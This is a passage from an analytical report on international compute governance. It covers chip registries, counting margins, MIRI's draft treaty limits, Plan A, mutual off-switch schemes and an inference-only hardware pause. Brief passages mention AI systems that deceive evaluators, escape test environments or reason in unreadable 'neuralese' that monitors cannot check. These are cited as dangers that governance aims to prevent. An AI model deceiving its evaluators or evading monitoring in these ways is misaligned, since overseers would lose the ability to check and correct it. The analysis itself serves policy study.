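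Memory is a bigger problem. The H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better at answering users' questions. In its November analysis, Epoch measured how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, taking into account memory and the links between chips. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

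One remedy would be a published list that gives every chip model one rating for training and another for inference. A technical body would revise the list as new formats appear, and each limit could use whichever rating suits its purpose. A chip's rating should be fixed when the chip is sold, because otherwise a revision could push a company over the limit even if it had bought nothing new.

The count also needs a rule for retired and idle chips. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, which barely matters at present. If chips last four years and cumulative sales grow 2.6-fold a year, only about 2 percent of all chips ever sold are older than that. But if sales stayed level for ten years, as they might under a cap, 60 percent would be, and ignoring retirements would be a serious mistake. Companies would then want their old chips subtracted from their totals, and inspectors would have to see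 those chips destroyed. Chips in storage should stay in the count, because their owner can install them within weeks or months.

The best way to keep the count current would be a registry that follows each chip by serial number from the factory to the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and seven include a registry of chip locations. They think a registry is technically feasible because so few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced chips, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Unlike satellite detection, a registry would work for sites of any size.

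This assessment covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may well be harder. Huawei and Cambricon use a separate Chinese supply chain, so a worldwide registry needs China's cooperation. The registry would also have to record every transfer. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and its sales records needn't show where the chips go next. If buyer and seller both had to report each transfer, the authorities would notice mismatches like the one between Malaysia and China within weeks instead of years.

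A registry covers only new chips, so owners would have to declare the ones they already have. The share of these older chips will shrink quickly if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, to 38 percent one year after the registry opens and 15 percent after two. But if a cap took effect the day the registry opened, the old chips would remain a large part of the stock until they wore out. It would be better to open the registry a few years before imposing the cap.

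Gaming chips can also run AI models, but Epoch leaves them out, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. Close to 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers, and data center chips are much better suited to large AI jobs. Registering every gamer's computer would be expensive and intrusive for a small gain in accuracy. A law could exempt consumer chips in homes and offices but count them when a large number are in one facility. That would still miss training spread over many small sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become easier.

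### The margin below the danger level

Suppose a treaty's drafters decide that more than 30 million H100-equivalents would endanger the world, and that inspectors will count the chips they have located. The limit on that count has to be below 30 million to allow for the chips that nobody has located.

If sales records show 20.2 million chips and inspectors find 19.2 million, 1 million are unaccounted for. But if the sales figure may be off by 10 percent, or about 2 million, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 3 million. The drafters have to allow for 3 million, so they can set the limit no higher than 27 million.

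The count is also out of date by the time anyone reads it. If it is three months old and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the real stock is 26 percent larger than reported, which lowers the limit to 27 ÷ 1.26, or about 21.5 million. That is 8.5 million below the danger level, though the best estimate of the unaccounted quantity was only 1 million.

Better records let the drafters set a higher limit:

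| Error in recorded sales | Age of the count | Highest safe limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 21.5 million |
| 1% | 3 months | 22.9 million |
| 10% | 1 month | 25.0 million |
| 1% | 1 month | 26.7 million |

In this example, monthly reporting helps more than a tenfold improvement in accuracy. The chip industry would have its own reason to support both, since they would let it sell about 5 million more H100-equivalents under the same danger level.

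A limit on the total does little about a small number of missing chips. To perform 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a developer needs about 2,900 H100s. That is one chip in 7,000 of the world's stock, and comparing sales with inventories is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal so small a gap. Inspectors of large plutonium plants also struggle to detect small but important losses, but for chips the amount that matters also shrinks as algorithms improve.

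### Capacity and work done

A regulator with a perfect inventory still wouldn't know how much computation anyone had used to train a model. A million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations. Their owner could use all of those operations to train one enormous model, to train more than a thousand models just above the EU's threshold, or to answer customers' questions without training anything, and the inventory would still list a million chips.

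An inventory can also miss short bursts of computing. Reaching 10^27 operations takes about 80,000 H100s running for a year or 950,000 running for a month. Inspectors who visited once a year might easily see the 80,000 but miss the 950,000 if someone borrowed them for only a month.

Electricity meters can show that AI chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or serving one. According to Epoch AI, idle time and maintenance keep the average power draw of large AI data centers to 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

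Developers rent so many of their chips that ownership records can point to the wrong company. OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned almost none of them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

To turn capacity into cumulative operations, a regulator needs to know which customer used which chips, for how long, at what speed and for which model. Cloud companies already record some of this for billing, but a company that trains on its own chips has no billing reason to do so. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven would register the chips' locations and five would require reports on how companies use their computing power.

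## Treaty drafts that cap training runs and chip clusters

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed give numbers for what an international agreement should allow. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It contains draft articles for a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

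### Levels for training runs

The draft has a trigger level at 10^22 FLOP and an absolute limit at 10^24.

- A developer needs no permission for a training run below 10^22 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run before it starts and give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
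- The draft bans runs above 10^24, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU asks only for notification. It would have blocked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the compute limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute.

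The trigger is 10^22 operations, 1 percent of the 10^24 limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would pass the trigger after 42 minutes and the limit in less than three days, so inspectors have to approve a run before it begins.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many have open weights, so the draft lets people keep using existing models but bans further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. That limit is tight by recent standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and roughly a fifth of that came after pre-training, which is about eight times what the draft would allow.

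All these limits apply to individual training runs, and the definitions don't make clear whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could improve a model in a hundred steps of just under 10^22 FLOP each without seeking permission. A negotiated text would need to count compute by model, as the EU does.

### Why sixteen chips

Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft also sets a threshold for hardware. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

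The limit on chips is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow outside those facilities. Sixteen H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 percent utilization perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second,

or about 2 × 10^23 a year. They would need five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Their figure is the better one for judging the draft, which counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation.

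| Level | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on new models) | 5 years | 2 years |

A limit of sixteen unmonitored chips is therefore a reasonable safeguard against training a large new model, but a poor one against illegally improving an existing one, which takes ten weeks to six months. To make that take two years as well, the drafters would have to lower the limit to one or two chips. They mention that it might have to come down to eight.

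A cluster also counts as too large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This covers slow chips with a lot of memory, such as Nvidia's H20. Fourteen H20s, at 96 gigabytes each, exceed the memory limit but are only about as fast as two H100s. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work on the same job or have a fast enough link between them. Otherwise an owner could divide 160 chips among ten buildings and finish a banned run in six months.

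### Declaring, moving and checking the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find all of its clusters above the threshold, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips.

Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters would usually have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could offer to buy the chips, or subsidize electricity for owners who hand them over.

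New chips would be counted at the factory. A factory would have to stop production if inspectors couldn't track its output. The treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, could also cap yearly production at roughly what is needed to replace aging chips. Without such a cap, the draft limits only the number of chips outside monitored facilities, not the total.

Inside the facilities, inspectors have to tell whether chips are running an existing model, which the draft permits, or training a new one. They would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and operators' declarations of what each chip did. They could also rerun a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. Chips they can't check must be switched off. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can eventually replace much of this, but they think a version able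 to withstand a capable state is two to five years away.

Finding the chips is the hardest part. At 40 percent utilization, 290 H100s could complete a banned run in 100 days, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small. Governments would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic, because inspecting every data center with enough power for 100 H100s would require visiting between 80 and 250 a day.

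A state that actively hides its chips is even harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But they point out that if every new chip goes on the register, inspectors have to find the hidden ones only once. A hidden stock with no additions shrinks as chips fail. If a tenth failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years. However, better algorithms would make the remaining chips more dangerous much faster than the stock would shrink.

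The drafters also considered phasing in the rules by cluster size, with 10 days to declare sites with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. That would better match what inspectors can do, but it would give the owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

### Levels in the other drafts

The other three drafts allow much larger training runs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives his levels in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. The levels in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, appear in a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column of the table is a calculation of how long the largest cluster not subject to special controls would take, at 40 percent of peak speed, to reach the amount of compute at which training is banned.

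| Draft | Duties for training begin | Training ban | Duties for clusters begin | Speed limit | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (16 H100s) | None | 5 years |
| Miotti and others | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 790 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s | 79 years |
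| Al Ramiah and others | None given | 10^25 FLOP (example) | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s (example) | 3 days |

MIRI's draft sets the lowest thresholds throughout. Its training ban is a thousand times stricter than Miotti's, but its chip threshold is only about six times stricter. That threshold could hardly be much lower without requiring ordinary office computers to be registered.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as examples, drawn from regulatory proposals, of thresholds that would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, however, lists 10^25 FLOP as a ban. The two examples also don't fit together, since a cluster at the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold would use up the training allowance in three days. The paper is mostly about how to enforce a limit, for instance with chips that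 stop working after a set number of operations.

Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a model as well as training it. Running a finished model on more chips doesn't add to its cumulative training compute, so a limit on training compute doesn't restrict how fast the model works. Clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

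### Aguirre's accounting rules

Aguirre wants to count every computation that could have affected the finished model, a set he calls the "compute causal graph". It includes fine-tuning, data preparation and, if another model wrote some of the data, that model's training. He stops tracing where a person has significantly changed the input.

Aguirre's count differs most from the EU's for distilled models. The hypothetical student model from the discussion of the EU AI Act learned from text written by a teacher trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU counts the compute used to write the text and train the student, a total of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre also counts the teacher's training, which raises the total to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

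Counting a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals seems too strict for a trigger, but it works better with a high absolute limit, because students of a teacher within the limit can usually be trained without exceeding it. It also stops a developer from getting around the ban by spreading training across several generations of models. Suppose three models in succession each take 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and each learns from text written by the one before. The third has a total of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and breaks Aguirre's limit of 10^27, though each run used less than half the limit.

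The rule is hard to apply to data from the internet, where much of the text now comes from AI. Read strictly, it adds to a model's total the compute of every chatbot whose writing appears in the web pages used for training, unless a person edited that writing enough, and someone would have to decide how much editing that requires.

Aguirre doesn't count discarded trials if people chose which model to keep. A developer could train ten models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, have an employee pick the best one and report only 5 × 10^26, a tenth of the compute used. The exemption is partly justified because failed experiments add little to a model's abilities. But choosing the best of ten does add something, and a developer could easily have a person sign off on a choice that software had made. MIRI's draft is stricter because its definition of a training run includes large searches over training settings.

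### A limit that has to fall

As algorithms improve, developers can train stronger models within a fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, while a newer estimate from Ho and colleagues is about sixfold. To keep out the same capabilities, the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22, where monitoring now begins, in 4.2 years at the slower rate or 2.6 years at the faster one. The 16-chip threshold would have to drop to a single chip in about 2.5 years at the slower rate or 1.5 years at the faster one. After that, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

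All the drafters who discuss the problem would let somebody revise the limit. Aguirre's international agency could lower it, or raise it if developers found a way to guarantee safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts adjust the limit whenever a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. If a set of broad tests that once took 10^25 FLOP to pass now took 2.5 × 10^24, the limit would fall to a quarter of its previous value. They admit the tests are imprecise and that the limit would need a substantial safety margin.

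In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, both the United States and China have to agree. A limit that must fall every year would therefore need a new agreement every year between two rivals, either of which might prefer to leave it unchanged. Writing a yearly reduction into the treaty would be safer, because the limit would then fall unless both governments agreed to stop it.

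Because of these difficulties, MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or that would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that somebody will find an approach that needs far less compute than current methods, which would make limits on chips much less useful.

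### Can compute caps slow research?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a cap might slow the improvement of algorithms without a separate ban. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who also helped draft the MIRI treaty, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps.

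About half of the 36 would have fit under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have fit under a cap of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model.

The experiments that produced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips from 2016. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization could repeat them all in less than two hours, and MIRI's draft would not require approval for any of them. The work on ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so under the draft it would have had to take place in a monitored facility.

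Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method could understate the effect of caps because he counted only published experiments, and researchers may have used much more compute on failures or on confirming that an idea works in large models. It could also overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap would economize, for example by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. His analysis also leaves out innovations in closed models and in later training.

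Caps may have more effect on future research. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. However, some of this growth probably happened because researchers had more chips available, so it doesn't prove that they needed them. The study supports MIRI's view that a treaty with limits on compute alone would gradually fail. It doesn't show whether a ban on research would work, and nobody seems to have measured how much one would slow progress.

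### Cost, liberty and enforcement

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these losses. Many experts give estimates around that number, but these are opinions rather than measurements, and the draft includes no estimate of the losses to compare with the risk. A government that put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably choose weaker rules.

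The permission to run existing models also assumes that none of them is dangerous. The drafters say that once a model can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, a treaty must also control how people run it. Each year of delay makes a treaty without such controls less likely to be enough.

One objection, based on liberty, is that a government could abuse a system that centralizes computing and tracks researchers. Thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills that the draft treats as sensitive. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a developer succeeds in building superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up controlling it. They also point to existing restrictions on nuclear research and suggest keeping the new powers narrow and public. Their comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is fairly close,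 since others will see little benefit from the added surveillance.

Enforcing MIRI's draft raises the same breakout problem as the Iran deal, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over a million H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 42 minutes and 10^27 in a month. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would give other countries much more time, perhaps a decade. They let countries keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to act would be enough. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

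If sanctions failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt a country's AI development. The draft gives this as one reason to gather chips in declared facilities, where others can disable them more easily. As with Iran, the threat gives governments a reason to hide some of their chips, yet the draft relies on them to declare their chips honestly.

### Where governments stand

No government has endorsed a limit of this kind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. President Trump rejected the idea within days because he wanted America to stay ahead of China, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao adds that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

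The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China's government objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. A Chinese standards committee's latest safety framework does name some of the dangers that concern MIRI, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. But the framework is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, and China's binding rules mainly cover companies that offer AI services to the public.

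Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later in September and agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump said before the meeting that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) concludes that they are not arms control. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two agreements may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

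Shortly before the summit, newspapers reported that American and Chinese experts had proposed "nuclear-style safeguards" for AI. The proposals concern military use, although the phrase suggests inspectors and inventories. The original text, *Advancing human control of military AI*, presents an American view from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, which published it, and a Chinese view from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline. None of the proposals described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* limits computing power, and neither government has officially endorsed them.

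MIRI's own plan for introducing its treaty starts with steps about this small. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they present as one possible path:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about data centers each year, and notify each other before large training runs.
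3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect, with other countries as members.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. Developers build it with those solutions in place.

The incident channel belongs to the second stage. The results the two governments announced in September include no exchange of data center locations or advance notice of training runs. A limit on either chips or training would depend on both.

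## Limiting the chips or limiting their use

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chips, training runs and research. Several proposals from 2026 would restrict less, and they differ on what can safely keep growing.

### Plan A: more chips, slower software

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks governments should do. *AI 2040* presents the scenario, called "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

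Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, describes how the deal begins. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of these existing chips.

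From about 2030, the deal restricts software but not hardware. Companies may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and a body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Models then improve mainly because companies train them on more chips. The world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) until 2033, roughly twice the current rate. Growth then slows to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year.

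One reason to prefer progress from more chips over progress from new software is that it can keep models' reasoning readable. Today's reasoning models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another model can check the steps for signs of bad intentions. More chips let developers make these models larger and more capable without changing how they reason, while new software might replace the readable steps with "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can interpret.

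Software also leaks more easily than hardware, since a researcher can memorize an algorithm. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, very roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under the full openness it recommends, and that 14 percent would leak even if researchers could not leave their sites or send messages out. The plan therefore relies mainly on keeping people from developing new algorithms.

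Growth also makes hidden chips less important. If hidden chips start at 1.5 percent of the stock and their number stays fixed while the declared stock grows 10,000-fold, they end up as about 0.00015 percent of the total. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

The plan argues against a much longer pause on the grounds that any deal will probably fall apart eventually. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The plan also calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could reach an intelligence explosion somewhat more than a decade after the deal. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up the next improvement.

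### The objection from accumulated chips

If the deal does fall apart, the chips will still be there. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from a research nonprofit, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The argument uses the AI Futures Project's own numbers:

1. Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude come to 2.1, so by the start of 2033 the stock is roughly 100 times larger. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9, or roughly another 100-fold by 2040.
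2. Each tenfold increase in chips makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
3. The stock has grown tenfold twice by 2033, so an explosion would run 5² = 25 times faster. By 2040 it has grown tenfold four times, which gives 5⁴ = 625.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The first step depends on a policy choice, since governments that control chip production could choose slower growth. Within the plan's own range for the years after 2033, the speed-up in 2040 could be anywhere from about 240 to 1,600. The second step is a modeling estimate about an event that nobody has observed, and the result is very sensitive to it:

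| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in chips | Total by 2033 | Total by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 5 times | 25 times | 625 times |

The factor of five also has to hold while the stock grows 10,000-fold. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that some steps, such as waiting for experimental results, take a fixed time however many chips are available. If such waiting took up 5 percent of the original year, or 18 days, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, and the speed-up in 2040 would fall from 625 to 19. This is a strong reason to doubt the figure of 600, but the overall objection mostly stands because 19 days is still very little time for governments to respond.

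How much the objection matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Forethought concedes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the plan would create much of the danger itself. The objection should therefore most worry people who are fairly optimistic about the present course, who are also the least likely to support a plan this drastic.

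Under Plan A, algorithms accumulate as well as chips. The algorithms that the Consortium forbids are public, so a government that broke the deal could use years of banned improvements at once. This stock never shrinks, because a published algorithm can't be made secret again. The number of companies and countries with enough chips for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion also grows through the 2030s.

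### Disabling the other side's chips

The AI Futures Project recognized this problem and proposed "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the data centers. The plan relies on the threat of a very large outflow instead of a limit on the stock.

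*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that could require such messages. The chip generates a random number, and whoever holds a secret key signs it. The chip then checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old permission.

One calculation in that paper assumes two permissions a day. If each lasted 12 hours, a chip could run for up to that long after the messages stopped, nearly as long as the 14-hour explosion in Forethought's figures for 2040. Shorter permissions would fix this, but a brief communications failure would shut down legitimate work.

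Forethought doubts that either side would detect a violation fast enough. A government preparing to cheat could tamper with the monitoring equipment or disable the off-switches in advance. It could also copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before the other side bombed its data centers. A third power would make the arrangement even harder. If some of Europe's data centers were within China's reach and the rest within America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it could reach.

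Forethought is most concerned that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works if both sides are too afraid to strike, but here the same fear would lead a government to let a violation pass. China would also weaken its own position by punishing the United States. In the 2040 scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Both also store chips where the other side can't destroy them, and the United States has 80 percent of these protected chips while China has 8 percent. Destroying all the other chips would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. The two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild.

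Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could be allowed to bomb the data centers without human approval, to remove the hesitation. But a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy. It would also put AI systems in charge of weapons, even though the plan is meant to keep AI under control.

Forethought would rather begin by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. There is some evidence that this would delay more capable AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combined a model of past progress with OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending on compute. In its projection, slower growth in compute delayed AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The paper calls the scenario illustrative, and the four-year delay is more informative than the dates.

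Forethought's main argument is that governments can easily add chips later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips after ten years of building them. This is a good argument about chips, but software is hard to reverse too. If governments started with software and changed their minds, the new algorithms would already be known, and some would have leaked to hidden projects. Forethought acknowledges the leaks and would favor algorithms that work only on very large clusters. It is unsure which route is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

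### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed shrinking the stock of chips that can train models. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarize the idea in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint. Factories would stop making these chips and switch to *inference-only* ones, which can run a finished model but are impractical for training a new one. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. The resulting pause in frontier AI development could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

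An inference-only chip restricts some operations that training requires but answering a question doesn't, as Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers could also build the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes out. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

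In the stock equation, additions of training-capable chips fall to zero and the phase-out supplies an outflow. If a share r leaves each year, then

stock after t years = starting stock × (1 − r)^t

With a starting stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, about what the world may have at the end of 2026, the result depends heavily on r:

| Removed each year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
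|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (wear alone) | 40.5 million | 29.5 million | 17.4 million |
| 30% | 24.5 million | 8.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 12.5 million | 1.6 million | 49,000 |

Wear alone would reduce the stock too slowly, so inspectors would have to watch owners destroy working chips. The remaining 1.4 million H100-equivalents could probably still support several training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's at once. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for that run over four to six months. Still, a breakdown would become less dangerous with time, whereas under Plan A it becomes more dangerous. If the factor of five also holds for decreases, an explosion limited to those 1.4 million H100-equivalents would run at about a twelfth of its original speed.

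Stopping new chips from being added to the stock should be easier than removing existing ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes tracking new production as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that a pause might fail without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. Fithian expects owners to leave long paper trails, partly because businesses report expensive equipment to get tax deductions.

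Until the old chips are gone, inspectors have to check, as under MIRI's draft, that they only run existing models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a demanding standard for this. Its author would be confident only with at least one of three checks:

- proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of a cluster's computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run can't build on its earlier steps
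- recomputing outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the channel for hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Fithian says the tools are still in development but argues that they need to catch only very large violations, because small ones would not advance the frontier.

His argument weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a cheater could match Astra after two years with about 2,800 chips instead of 100,000. A pause would probably slow that progress, and matching an old model is easier than surpassing it, but a worrying violation would still take fewer chips over time.

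The hardwired pause sets no limit on inference-only chips. Holliday points out that AI systems couldn't train their successors on these chips but could use them to look for better training methods, which would accumulate until somebody had the chips to try them. The chip factories would also remain, and could presumably return to making training-capable chips if the agreement collapsed. Companies whose models are approved would face no new competitors, so Eichengreen and his co-authors want regulation to stop these companies from exploiting their position. They would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could train models openly.

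### Shares of a company's computing power

A government could restrict how companies use their chips rather than restrict the chips themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers tentative proposals that the United States could adopt without China. One would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable.

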